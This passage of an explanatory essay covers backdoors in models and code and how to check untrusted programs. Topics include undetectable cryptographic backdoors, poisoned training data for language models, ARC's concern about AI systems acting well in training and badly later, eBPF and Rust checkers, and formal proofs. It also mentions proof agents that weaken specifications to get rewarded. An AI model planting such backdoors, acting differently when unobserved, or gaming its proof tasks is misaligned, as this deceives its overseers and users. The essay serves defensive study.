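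The first backdoor works with any model. It adds a check that only someone with a secret key can satisfy, as with a digital signature. If the bank can only run the model, it has no realistic chance of finding an input that activates the backdoor. If the bank can read the model, it may notice the check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

This result also applies directly to ordinary code, where it is a problem for judges who rely on witnesses. Unlike `may_open`, a signature check doesn't reveal an input the judge could use to trigger the backdoor. The judge would have to reject the program for containing a check that nobody can explain, without ever seeing the backdoor work.

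The second kind of backdoor withstands full inspection, but Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated it only for two simple types of neural network. Training these networks starts from a large set of random numbers. The firm replaces them with numbers that contain a secret pattern and otherwise trains the network honestly. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting network from one without the backdoor, even with access to all the weights and training data.

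The bank could protect itself by supplying the random numbers, since whoever chooses them could use them to hide a backdoor. People wanted to know where the NSA's seeds came from for the same reason. Most ordinary programs contain few unexplained numbers, so they offer little room to hide a backdoor this way. If a program does contain a long table of random-looking constants, it would be worth asking where they came from.

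Two later papers extend these results to more networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) covers any training method, provided that the firm obfuscates the finished network before releasing it. The paper describes its constructions as purely theoretical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) requires no obfuscation, but the networks must begin with a fixed layer of random numbers and meet some other conditions. The backdoor lets the trainer take any input and find a very different one that the network treats as almost the same. Honestly trained networks of this type also contain such pairs, but nobody can find them efficiently without the trainer's secret.

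| Result | Applies to | Who can't detect the backdoor | What an honest model must also contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signature check | any model | anyone who can only run the model | nothing special |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, altered random numbers | two simple types of network | anyone with limited computing time | random numbers |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | any obfuscated network | anyone with limited computing time | obfuscation |
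| Bogdanov and colleagues | deep networks with a random first layer | anyone, apart from a small statistical difference | a random first layer |

The last column matters because "undetectable" means only that a backdoored model looks like some harmless model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), for instance, compares backdoored models with harmless ones to which the researchers added random noise. These harmless models don't have to resemble models produced by normal training. If honest suppliers don't add such noise, its presence could make a model stand out.

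### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested running a model on several slightly altered copies of each input and averaging the answers, so that a small, precise change no longer has much effect. The defender needs to know roughly how large the attacker's changes can be. The method also assumes that similar inputs should get similar answers. That is often untrue of ordinary software, such as a locker's, which should reject a passcode with one wrong digit.

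*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) starts from an older idea that works for some ordinary programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15 percent of inputs. To add 38 and 45, the user picks a random number, say 17, and has the program calculate 38 + 17 = 55, 45 − 17 = 28 and 55 + 28 = 83. All three answers are right about 61 percent of the time, so repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives the correct sum. The program would also hardly ever receive the request "38 + 45", so a backdoor triggered by that request would rarely activate.

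This works because a sum can be calculated in many equivalent ways. Lockers have no such structure, since knowing the answer for one code doesn't help predict the answer for another.

In Christiano and colleagues' setting, the attacker chooses the function but the trigger is random. In this work, the attacker may choose the trigger, but the correct answers must follow a known kind of pattern, such as a nearly linear one.

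### Backdoors that come from training data

Many backdoors in language models come from *poisoned* training data, to which an attacker has added examples that train the model to misbehave when a trigger appears in its input. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that the attacker's rule can't have cryptographic protection if it reaches the model only through the labels on those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could repeat the training and learn the same rule. If a rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't get it into the model this way.

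Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker tried to teach each model a secret rule for recognising triggers, and the defender tried to learn the rule from an equal number of examples. With 10,000 examples of triggers and an easy rule, the attacker's models recognised triggers with 86 to 94 percent accuracy and the defender's with 85 to 93 percent. With a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

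The defender still has to obtain examples of triggers, and Kaneko acknowledges that an attacker can make this difficult. The result also does not protect against backdoors in hand-written code, because the programmer can write any rule directly into the program.

### Theorems and real programs

The impossibility results show that some attacker could defeat every efficient defender, but the backdoors in real programs may not be hard to find. The XZ attacker didn't use indistinguishability obfuscation, and a skilled person could have found the backdoors that models missed in BinaryAudit.

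The possibility results are no easier to apply, because real attackers choose their own triggers. ARC studies backdoors because it worries that an AI system might behave well during training and badly later. In that case, the trigger would depend on the system's own reasoning, and ARC doubts that a defence based on learning would still work.

A judge has some control over the class *F*, an advantage that the game leaves out. An attacker who may submit any circuit can use obfuscation, but obfuscation is much harder to hide if the judge accepts only short functions with clear names, stated limits and no unexplained constants. Still, nobody has proved that readable code is defendable. Christiano and colleagues couldn't settle the question even for shallow circuits, in which each input passes through only a few layers of operations.

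The judge can also refuse obfuscated code without proving that it contains a backdoor. A colleague or an AI agent seldom has an honest reason to submit a deliberately unreadable change to a company's own program, and the judge needs to be able to read the change to approve it. Refusal is harder with commercial software, because honest companies also hide their code to protect trade secrets. Kalavasis and colleagues give the example of Microsoft Office, which Microsoft distributes only in compiled form.

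A rule against unreadable code would also exclude every program that contains a large neural network, since such networks are hard to understand even when nobody has obfuscated them. The judge could ask for records of how the developers made these programs. In the proof about circuits, a defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily recognise the trigger. ARC takes this as a sign that information about how a model was trained might expose a backdoor even when the finished model doesn't.

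## Ruling on a program without running it

No tool, however much computing time it has, can correctly determine from the code of every program whether that program will ever do one forbidden thing, such as erase the disk.

### Why no checker can always be right

Suppose someone has written `will_erase`, which accepts any program and always returns the right answer: "True" if the program would ever erase the disk and "False" if it wouldn't. Take any program P and any input x, and put them into this program:

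```python
def test_program():
    simulate(P, x)    # P can't touch the real disk from in here
    erase_disk()
```

The last line runs only if the simulation finishes, so `test_program` erases the disk if P eventually stops on input x and never does if P runs forever. Anyone could find out whether P stops by passing `test_program` to `will_erase`, without running either program. But deciding whether a program stops is the *halting problem*, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure solves it for every program and input. So `will_erase` can't exist. The same argument works for any other forbidden action.

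Fred Cohen, who did some of the earliest research on computer viruses, gave a more direct argument. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, imagined a virus that runs the virus detector on itself and then does the opposite of what the detector predicts. For disks, it would look like this:

```python
def contrary():
    if not will_erase(contrary):
        erase_disk()
```

If `will_erase` returns "True", the program leaves the disk alone, and if it returns "False", the program erases it, so either answer is wrong. The journal version, *Computer Viruses* (1987), concludes that defence against viruses is infeasible in large classes of systems.

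Henry Gordon Rice had already proved a much more general result in 1951, now called *Rice's theorem*. If some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the number 7305918264401127, which a simple search can always establish. But no tool can decide for every program whether a comparison with that number will ever open a locker.

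### What the theorems leave possible

These results rule out a checker that handles every program, always finishes, never accepts a dangerous program and never refuses a safe one. A checker can still meet any three of these conditions.

| Condition given up | Consequence for the judge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Never refuses a safe program | Some safe programs can't run | The Linux checker described below |
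| Never accepts a dangerous program | Some dangerous programs get through | A tool that looks for known viruses |
| Always finishes | The judge may wait forever | Simulating the program until it misbehaves |
| Handles every program | Authors must use a restricted language | A language without loops |

Computer scientists call a checker *sound* if it never accepts a program that breaks the rule. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects every program is sound. It is harder to build a sound checker that accepts enough safe programs to be useful.

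Cohen, too, suggested that people might accept false alarms and some missed viruses in order to catch many others. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, argues that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless", because defenders can redefine the problem and look for solutions that work well in practice. Bergstra and Ponse (2004), in *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result*, replace Cohen's question with a weaker one about the risk of a security hazard, and a procedure can decide this weaker question for a large class of program behaviours.

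The theorems concern programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so a checker could in principle go through them all. But one kilobyte of memory has 2<sup>8192</sup> possible states, far too many for any computer to check.

A judge also has to define what is forbidden, which can be harder than it seems. Cohen defines a virus as a program that modifies other programs to include a version of itself. A compiler that compiles its own next version fits this definition, although most people would consider it legitimate.

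### How Linux checks programs before they enter the kernel

The *kernel* is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and every other program. Linux's eBPF feature lets people add small programs to the running kernel, for example to filter network traffic or measure performance. A faulty program in the kernel could crash the machine or let someone take control of it, so Linux first checks each one with a program called the verifier.

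*eBPF verifier*, part of the Linux documentation, describes two steps. First, the verifier examines the order in which instructions can run and rejects programs with loops or with instructions that can never run. (Since 2019, Linux has accepted some loops if the verifier can follow them to their end.) Second, it simulates every possible path through the program from the first instruction, recording what each *register* (a small store for values the processor is working on) could contain along the way.

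The verifier enforces rules such as these:

- A program can't read a register before writing to it.
- It can use a value as a memory address only if the verifier has recorded that value as a valid pointer, meaning the address of something the program may use. Adding two pointers produces an ordinary number.
- It can read from its temporary storage only where it has already written.
- If a kernel function might return an empty pointer, the program must test for that before using the result.
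- It can call only those kernel functions that Linux allows for its type of program, and must give them the right types of value.

For each number, the verifier keeps a minimum and a maximum. Suppose a program has a table with 16 entries, numbered from 0 to 15, and receives a number that it uses to choose one. In simplified form:

```c
index = read_number();    /* could be any 64-bit number */
if (index > 15)
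    return 0;
return table[index];      /* 16 entries of 8 bytes each */
```

After the first line, the verifier's range for `index` is 0 to 2<sup>64</sup> − 1. The test splits the program into two paths, one where `index` is at least 16 and the program ends, and one where `index` is between 0 and 15. The last entry starts 8 × 15 = 120 bytes into the table and ends at byte 128, where the table ends. Every possible read stays inside the table, so the verifier accepts the program.

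Without the test, `index` could be any number when the program reads the table, so the verifier rejects the program. It does this even if the input never exceeds 15 in practice, because nothing in the program guarantees that limit.

The verifier also tracks individual bits, so the programmer could replace the test with `index = index & 15`, which keeps the last four bits and sets the others to zero. Four bits can hold only the numbers 0 to 15, so the verifier would accept this version too.

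### Safe programs that the verifier refuses

Because the verifier keeps a separate range for each register, it can lose track of how two values are related. In the next example, `a` and `b` are each between 0 and 255:

```c
sum = a + b;
if (sum > 15)
    return 0;
return table[a];          /* safe, but refused */
```

Neither number can be negative, so if their sum is at most 15, `a` is also at most 15. This is obvious to a person, but the verifier narrows only the range for `sum` after the test, and its range for `a` still goes up to 255. To get the program accepted, the programmer has to add a redundant test of `a`.

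The verifier refuses some operations as a precaution. If a program takes a pointer into a network packet and adds a number that might need more than 16 bits, the result could overflow and point to somewhere before the start of the packet. The verifier then ignores any later check that the pointer is within the packet, and refuses to let the program read through it. In secure mode, it refuses all arithmetic on pointers so that the kernel's addresses don't leak to ordinary users.

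As with symbolic execution, following every path would often take too long, so the verifier saves some of the states it has examined. If it has accepted the rest of the program from a given point for every `index` from 0 to 15, and later reaches that point with an `index` from 3 to 7, it can skip the rest because the earlier check covers it. The documentation calls this *pruning*. Pruning makes verification practical, but it complicates the verifier, and a mistake in comparing states could cause it to skip a path it should have checked.

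A weak judge can rely on the verifier without understanding the program or trusting its author, because the verifier applies the same rules to every program and rejects any that it can't show to follow them.

However, those rules mostly concern memory, so passing them doesn't make a program harmless. Suppose `read_note` were an eBPF program with a table of 100 notes. The verifier would require every position to be between 0 and 99, but customer 3 could still read customer 4's note by requesting slot 10. `may_open` would also pass, since comparing a code with a fixed number breaks none of the rules.

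Other systems leave more of the checking until the program runs. Java compilers produce *bytecode*, compact instructions that Java normally checks before running them, for instance to make sure that none uses a number as a pointer. Browsers validate WebAssembly, a format for running compiled programs in web pages, in a similar way. Neither check proves that an index is in range. Java tests each index as the program runs and raises an error if it is too large. WebAssembly stops a program that reaches outside the memory the browser gave it, but the program can still write past the end of a table and overwrite its own data. Both systems would therefore accept the unbounded index that the eBPF verifier rejects, but they guarantee less before the program starts.

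### Flaws in the verifier

The *trusted base* of a check is everything that must be correct for its verdict to be reliable. For eBPF, this includes the verifier itself, the rest of the kernel, the component that translates the program into machine instructions, and the processor.

The verifier is a long, subtle program with many flaws. In its December 2026 study of logic bugs, Anthropic also had Claude attempt an informal proof that the verifier accepts only safe programs. Antipov reports that this uncovered more than a hundred violations. The method suits a verifier well because the rule is specified from the start.

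Each of the hundred violations is a case in which the verifier reasons incorrectly, but press accounts don't report how many of them an attacker could use. At least one was serious. According to Antipov, CVE-2026-98041 allowed someone with an ordinary account on a machine to gain greater privileges, and had been in the kernel since 2020. The verifier was wrong about whether a pointer could be empty, so it allowed a dangerous read. Kernel developers have fixed that flaw and have been releasing fixes for others over the past few months.

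Kernel Dispatch's *Linux mainline* (2026) describes a batch of such fixes from early September. Several independent flaws, including errors in pruning, had let unsafe programs pass. On affected systems, an unprivileged user's program could have crashed the kernel or gained control. AI has also sped up the repairs. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that this part of Linux received more AI-written fixes than bug reports during work on a recent kernel version.

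These flaws should worry a judge more when the program's author may be dishonest. An honest programmer is unlikely to write code that happens to depend on an error in the verifier, but a dishonest one can search for such an error and needs only one. Still, a shared verifier has an advantage over reviewing programs one at a time, because fixing an error in it protects against every later program that would have exploited that error.

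### Flaws in the Rust compiler

Programmers often choose Rust because its compiler also acts as a checker. The compiler should refuse any code that could access invalid memory, unless that code is marked `unsafe`. To catch all such code, it also rejects some safe programs, as the eBPF verifier does.

Anthropic had Claude try to prove that the promise holds, and the model found several dozen exceptions. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes the most striking one, in which the compiler accepts a five-line program with no `unsafe` code that reads memory after freeing it. Developers traced the flaw to a version from April 2019, and on 3 December 2026 they were still working on a fix. Rust's maintainers count about 178 similar open issues.

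Anyone can confirm the error by running the five lines in Miri, a tool that detects invalid memory use as a Rust program runs, without having to follow Claude's reasoning about the compiler. Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers, isn't a Rust expert, so he had developers who are experts check the example before he reported it. Other suspected errors are still waiting for this kind of check, because Carlini didn't want to flood the project with poor reports.

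Anthropic describes the Rust findings as bugs, not security vulnerabilities in the traditional sense. That is reasonable if people use the compiler to catch their own mistakes, since few would hit these cases by accident. It is less reassuring for a judge who approves a stranger's program because it is written in Rust and contains no `unsafe` code.

In October 2026, jsnell reported another way to get the compiler to accept code that it should refuse, in *struct's lifetime requirements can be bypassed via covariant field assignment*. Owen (2026) writes in *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* that the Rust project considers this flaw a high priority, but that exploiting it takes deliberately malicious code. It therefore poses little risk of accidents, but someone planting a backdoor would be writing that kind of code.

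Besides the compiler, the trusted base includes Rust's standard libraries, which contain `unsafe` sections where the compiler relies on the programmer to prevent memory errors. Bae (2026), in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, reports that researchers at Microsoft found memory errors in these libraries, some of which safe code can trigger. A program with no `unsafe` code of its own may therefore still misuse memory through a library that almost every Rust program depends on.

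### Predicting behaviour by reading

A language model can also rule on a program without running it, including on questions far beyond memory. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) cites work by Sultan and colleagues on the halting problem, in which language models predicted whether programs would stop about as well as some specialised tools, but often couldn't give a valid proof. This doesn't contradict Turing, because the models are sometimes wrong.

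Ugare and Chandra, who work at Meta, wanted to make such predictions more reliable. Their main task was to compare two patches and predict whether the project's tests would give the same results with both. They limited the question to the existing tests because no general method can decide whether two programs always behave alike. This also let them check the predictions by running the tests.

The model could search the whole project and read the tests, but it couldn't run the project's code or look at its history. It could run short Python scripts of its own to check how the language behaves. In the standard set-up, it reasoned however it liked. In the other, which Ugare and Chandra call *semi-formal reasoning*, it had to fill in a template:

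1. State the definition: two patches are equivalent if every test gives the same result with both.
2. Describe what each patch changes and what the tests check.
3. For each test, predict whether it will pass with the first patch and with the second, and trace the steps of the program that lead to each result.
4. If a test gives different results, name it and point to the code responsible.
5. Draw the conclusion from the definition.

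One example comes from Django, a widely used set of tools for building websites. Two patches were meant to print the last two digits of a year:

```python
format(year, "04d")[-2:]    # patch 1
"%02d" % (year % 100)       # patch 2
```

With standard reasoning, the model concluded that both patches print "76" for the year 476, which would be true if `format` were Python's built-in function. When the model had to trace the call, it found that the same file defines its own `format` function, which expects a date instead of a number, so Patch 1 would crash.

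A weak judge can confirm that finding without understanding the rest of Django, because the model's answer cites line 340 of the file, where the judge can look for the definition. Ugare and Chandra intended the completed templates to be easier to check by hand than a full record of the model's work, but they didn't test whether people can check them.

Two other tasks used similar templates. In one, the model answered 15 questions about how real programs behave, and other models graded the answers against criteria written by experts. In the other, it received a failing test and had to locate the faulty lines. The table counts a bug as located if the model's first five guesses covered every faulty region.

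| Task | Model | Standard reasoning | With template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 difficult pairs of patches | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2% | 88.8% |
| 200 AI-written patches, each compared with a correct one | Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.0% | 93.0% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 91.5% |
| 15 questions about code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.3% | 87.0% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2% | 84.8% |
| Locating 90 bugs | Claude Opus 4.5 | 43.3% | 47.8% |
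| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.1% | 30.0% |

Guessing would be right about half the time on the 200 patches, and a simple comparison of the patches' text was right 73 percent of the time. The template clearly helped both models on this task, but it did little for Sonnet 4.5 on the other two. It also roughly doubled or tripled the number of steps Opus 4.5 took to compare patches. Some of the projects may have been in the models' training data, which could raise all the scores but should matter less for the comparison between the two set-ups.

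For the 170 difficult pairs, the published percentages also show how many errors were false alarms and how many were differences that the model overlooked:

| | Standard reasoning | With template |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly reported a difference (100 equivalent pairs) | 22 | 7 |
| Overlooked a difference (70 non-equivalent pairs) | 15 | 12 |

Most of the improvement therefore came from fewer false alarms. Even with the template, the model missed 17 percent of the real differences, compared with 21 percent without it.

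### Code written to mislead

A model filling in the template can still skip cases and make unsupported claims, as Ugare and Chandra's error analysis shows, although they describe the template as a certificate that prevents both. No software checks that the entries are true. Sometimes the model assumed what a function did without tracing it, despite the instructions. When it couldn't see an outside library's source code, it guessed what the code did from the function names. In other cases it noticed a difference and wrongly dismissed it as irrelevant. On one of the 15 questions, it carefully traced five functions but missed later code that already handled the problem it had found, and it gave a confident wrong answer.

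The model made these errors on code written by people trying to fix a bug. The second `format` function in Django misled it by accident, but someone hiding a backdoor can choose the names, libraries and structure of the program to mislead it. Like recall, the 93 percent accuracy is only an average, and an attacker doesn't have to submit a typical patch. An attacker who can query the same model can search for one of the rare programs it gets wrong. By Cohen's argument, any checker that always gives an answer will get some programs wrong, however high its average accuracy.

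Misleading names don't affect the eBPF verifier, because its rules depend on what the instructions do. It rejects a program if it can't establish that an index is in range, whereas the model in this study had to give a verdict even when it was guessing. The verifier's acceptance is therefore much stronger evidence for the few properties it covers, unless the program exploits a flaw in the verifier.

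The model can still detect things that the verifier can't. To show that `may_open` opens a locker only for that locker's own code, the model would have to justify both lines that return "True", and it couldn't justify the second under that rule. Tracing each path this way makes an undisguised backdoor harder to overlook. Ugare and Chandra suggest applying their method to security vulnerabilities but haven't tested it on them.

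The main intended use is training models to write code, which requires verdicts on a huge number of patches. Reading a patch can take less work than setting up its project and running the tests. Training can tolerate a few wrong verdicts among thousands because the others average them out, but this doesn't help a judge deciding whether a single program may run.

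## Asking for a proof about the code

The eBPF verifier rejects the program that reads `table[a]` after testing that `a + b` is at most 15, although the programmer could easily explain why `a` is in range. A verifier that could check such explanations wouldn't have to find them itself.

### The supplier proves and the receiver checks

George Necula developed this idea in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). The supplier of a program sends it with a proof that it obeys the receiver's rules:

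1. The receiver publishes a *specification*, an exact statement of what a program must or must not do, such as "never read outside the table".
2. The supplier writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification.
3. The receiver's software goes through the program and derives the statement that must be true for the program to meet the specification.
4. A *proof checker* tests whether every step of the proof follows from earlier steps by one of a few fixed rules, and whether the last step is the statement from step 3.
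5. If the proof passes, the receiver runs the program.

In the example, the statement is that for all `a` and `b` from 0 to 255, if `a + b` ≤ 15, then `a` ≤ 15. The proof could read:

- 0 ≤ `b`, because `b` is between 0 and 255.
- `a` ≤ `a + b`, by adding `a` to both sides.
- `a + b` ≤ 15, because the program has just tested it.
- `a` ≤ 15, from the two previous lines.

The checker needs only a few rules of arithmetic to confirm this. If someone later alters the program, step 3 produces a new statement. Either the old proof doesn't prove that statement and the checker rejects it, or it does and the altered program also obeys the rule.

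Necula and Peter Lee tried the method on small programs that filter network traffic, which is one of the uses of eBPF today. Checking each proof took a few milliseconds, and the filters then ran at full speed without further checks.

Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the checker only has to decide whether a given text is a valid proof, which is much easier than deciding whether a program is safe. However, a safe program is rejected if nobody can supply a proof.

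A proof lets a judge check the claim that no input breaks a rule, just as a witness lets the judge check the claim that a particular input breaks it. A weak judge can then rely on the proof checker and the specification instead of the strong reviewer's ability, care or honesty, because a correct checker rejects false proofs no matter who wrote them. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, points out that proofs grow with the program but nobody needs to read them. People validate the checker once for all programs, and the statements about each program are much shorter than the proofs.

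For decades, producing the proof, which is the supplier's job, took too much work for most software. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Experts spent years producing a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C do exactly what their specification says. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) attributes the recent revival of interest in formal verification mainly to AI, which writes programs that people don't fully understand and also makes proofs easier to produce.

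### No crashes in 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest attempt so far to have a model do the supplier's work. Anthropic and a company called Theorem started from existing tests in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source projects. Each test has an *entry point*, a short program that passes an input to some of a library's functions. A fuzzer runs it on as many inputs as time allows. Anthropic and Theorem turned the same test into a statement about every input:

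*For any input under 64 MiB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.*

Claude proved this for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. The number of possible inputs below that size has more than 160 million digits, so testing could not have covered them all. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a program for developing and checking proofs, whose small central checker confirmed them.

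The statements concern compiled programs, in the machine instructions of the RISC-V family of processors. A judge therefore doesn't have to trust the compiler that produced those programs. If it had introduced an error that could make one crash, the proof would have failed. But the proofs also assume a simplified computer:

- **A single thread.** The program does one thing at a time. Many real programs run several threads at once, which can interfere with each other's data.
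- **Static linking.** The file contains all the library code it uses. Most Linux programs load some of theirs from separate files when they start.
- **Fixed memory.** The program has a set amount of memory to work with.
- **A model of Linux.** A formal description takes the place of the real system and defines how it responds to the program's requests.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that the model excludes misbehaving hardware. Anthropic notes that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with dynamic linking and a different standard C library. For them, the proofs are good evidence that the source code handles memory correctly, but they don't cover the program being run, which was compiled differently, so these users still have to trust their compiler.

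The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof, with roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. For cJSON, a library for reading a common data format, 391 lines of C required about 630,000 lines of proof, or some 1,600 per line of code. A judge reading one line per second would need more than four working weeks to read the cJSON proof, so the method would be useless if anyone had to read the proofs.

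### What a failed proof means

As with the informal proofs used to search for logic bugs, a step that Claude can't prove may point to a bug, or Claude may have overlooked a fact needed to prove it. If Claude can construct an input that makes the step fail, that input is a witness.

OpenNET reports that the work found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, and that Claude prepared fixes for them. One was a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Claude then had to prove the property for the repaired code, so some of the 239 proofs presumably don't apply to the versions people had installed. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no changes, along with the specifications it couldn't prove.

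In a more direct comparison of the two approaches, random testing missed five of seven planted bugs. A proof can't miss such a bug, because no valid proof of the no-crash statement exists for a program that crashes on an allowed input. Seven bugs are too few to estimate reliably how much fuzzing misses, but the result is consistent with the discovery of hundreds of unplanted errors in code that had been fuzzed for years.

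A proof attempt can also fail when the program is safe. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* observes that a correct formal description of a program can be written in a way that makes it very hard to prove anything about the program. A judge who receives no proof therefore learns less than one who receives a witness, because the program may be unsafe or the prover may have given up.

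### What the judge still has to trust

The trusted base of a proof includes the checker, the model of the machine and the specification, and a mistake in any of them can make a valid proof worthless. According to Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, a person can check a bug report from testing, which concerns one input, whereas a proof covers all inputs and its unproved parts are hard for people to check. Keles thinks people should name the verified properties instead of calling software "formally verified".

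Some of these weak points have already caused problems. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of the compression library zlib that its developers had verified in Lean, a proof system similar to Rocq. The fuzzer found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the software that runs compiled Lean programs. The proof relied on the runtime working correctly. The Ethereum Foundation lists more things to trust for SP1, a system with partly verified components, including the tools that translate SP1's rules and the official description of RISC-V into Lean, the theorem statements, and any axioms they use.

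One response is to shrink the trusted base. Working on compiled programs does this by removing the compiler from it. Keles calls this a great example but considers the remaining base "still huge", since both the processor and Linux need accurate models.

Leip's work at the security company Zellic, with a partner called V12, shows how much detail such a model can involve. They target x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers, and glibc, the usual C library on Linux. Even a simple program runs a lot of library code before its own first line. The function that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions and four jumps in the RISC-V library that Anthropic used, but 316 instructions and 45 jumps in the version that glibc selected on Zellic's machine.

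By the end of October 2026, after about six weeks, Zellic and V12 had a proof covering complete runs of one x86 program. It shows that every run that reaches the program's main function ends in a specified way, but a run may still crash or get stuck during start-up. The proof assumes a particular processor, a kernel that doesn't refuse memory requests, and no outside interference with the program.

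The assumption about the processor is easy to overlook. Because glibc chooses its machine code to suit the processor, a judge whose processor differs from the one assumed in the proof may be running instructions that the proof doesn't cover. If the supplier publishes the list of assumptions, a judge can check it against their own machine without understanding any of the proof.

### Proofs about the wrong program

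Anthropic's proofs concern the actual machine instructions. In much AI-written verification, a model instead reads the source code, writes its own formal version, and proves theorems about that version. Tolmach and Klaus, of the verification company Runtime Verification, object that this version is only the AI's interpretation of the program. It may leave out an error case, and no proof about it will reveal the omission.

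For the SysMoBench benchmark, researchers asked Claude to describe Etcd, a database that keeps several machines in agreement. Claude roughly reproduced the description in the appendix of a well-known paper on the method Etcd uses. Its description passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100 percent for correct syntax but about 46 percent for agreement with the real program.

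A formal copy can still be very useful for finding bugs. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 copy functions from the standard Python interpreter into Lean. Before trying to prove anything about a copy, they compare it with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and a second agent then has to approve the work. By 9 November, 4,071 functions had passed, and the project had produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the reported bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

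These comparisons catch many copying mistakes but protect only weakly against a backdoor. A copy of `may_open` that left out the function's third comparison would agree with the original on practically every random code. The proof that the copy opens a locker only for that locker's code would then be valid, but the real function would still open for 7305918264401127.

To rule this out, someone has to prove that the copy and the program behave alike, or avoid using a copy. For parts of its blockchain software, Category Labs proves a property of a model and then proves that the real C++ function is equivalent to the model. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating programs mechanically with an independently verified or tested translator, because correcting one of its rules corrects every program that uses the rule.

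### Proofs of the wrong statement

A specification can also fail to capture what people meant. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from a study called FaithformBench, which gave a model a false piece of arithmetic to formalise: if 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>*x*+2</sup> = 51. The right answer is 45, which is 5 × 9. In its formal version, the model declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, so the condition is never met and the statement counts as true. A checker would accept a proof of it, although the proof doesn't establish anything about the original arithmetic.

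Another study they cite found that 89.5 percent of an agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematics passed Lean's basic checks, but only 60.5 percent matched the original meaning. In a study of program specifications, other models judged the specifications and missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

People make these mistakes too. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) examined CLEVER, a benchmark for writing programs with proofs, and found that 80 of its 161 entries had arguably wrong specifications that the benchmark's makers had accepted. Some natural-language descriptions can also reasonably be read in several ways, so two careful people might write different specifications for the same task.

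The danger is greater if the same model writes the specification and the proof. An agent rewarded for finishing proofs can make its task easier by weakening the statement. The usual defence is to settle the statement before the agent starts the proof. Axiom, a company that builds such agents, has people review the specification and the translation of the program. A tool called a comparator then checks the theorem, so that the agent can't prove something else unnoticed.

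The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, so Anthropic had less need to rely on Claude's idea of what the libraries should do. "Doesn't crash" is also hard to misunderstand, but such a specification captures very little of a program's purpose.

### Backdoors that don't crash

`may_open` never crashes and returns either "True" or "False" for every locker number and code. If someone compiled it and asked Claude for a proof of the kind Anthropic published, Claude could write a valid one with the third comparison still in place. **A proof that a program never crashes does not show that it has no backdoor**, because a backdoor can work without causing an error.

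Like the eBPF verifier's rules, such a proof might not protect the notes service's customers. A version of `read_note` that refused only positions outside the whole list could have a valid proof that it won't crash and still leak other people's notes.

The proofs may also cover a different build from the one an attacker altered. The XZ backdoor targeted x86 Linux systems, so a RISC-V build of the library would not have contained it.

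Excluding the backdoor in `may_open` takes a specification of what the function is for:

*`may_open(lockers, number, code)` returns "True" exactly when `number` is in `lockers` and `code` equals `lockers[number]`.*

No proof of this exists for the version with the secret number, because it also returns "True" for a code that isn't the locker's own. The person who wrote the specification didn't need to know the number or suspect a backdoor. If the function hid its trigger behind a digital signature, as in the work of Goldwasser and colleagues, the supplier still couldn't produce the proof, and the judge could refuse the program for that reason.

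For `read_note`, we only need to say what the answer may depend on. If two lists of notes have the same length and agree on everything belonging to customer 3, the function must respond the same way with both lists to any request from customer 3. Computer scientists call this kind of rule *noninterference*, a term Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. The function breaks the rule when customer 3 requests slot 10, because the answer changes with customer 4's first note.

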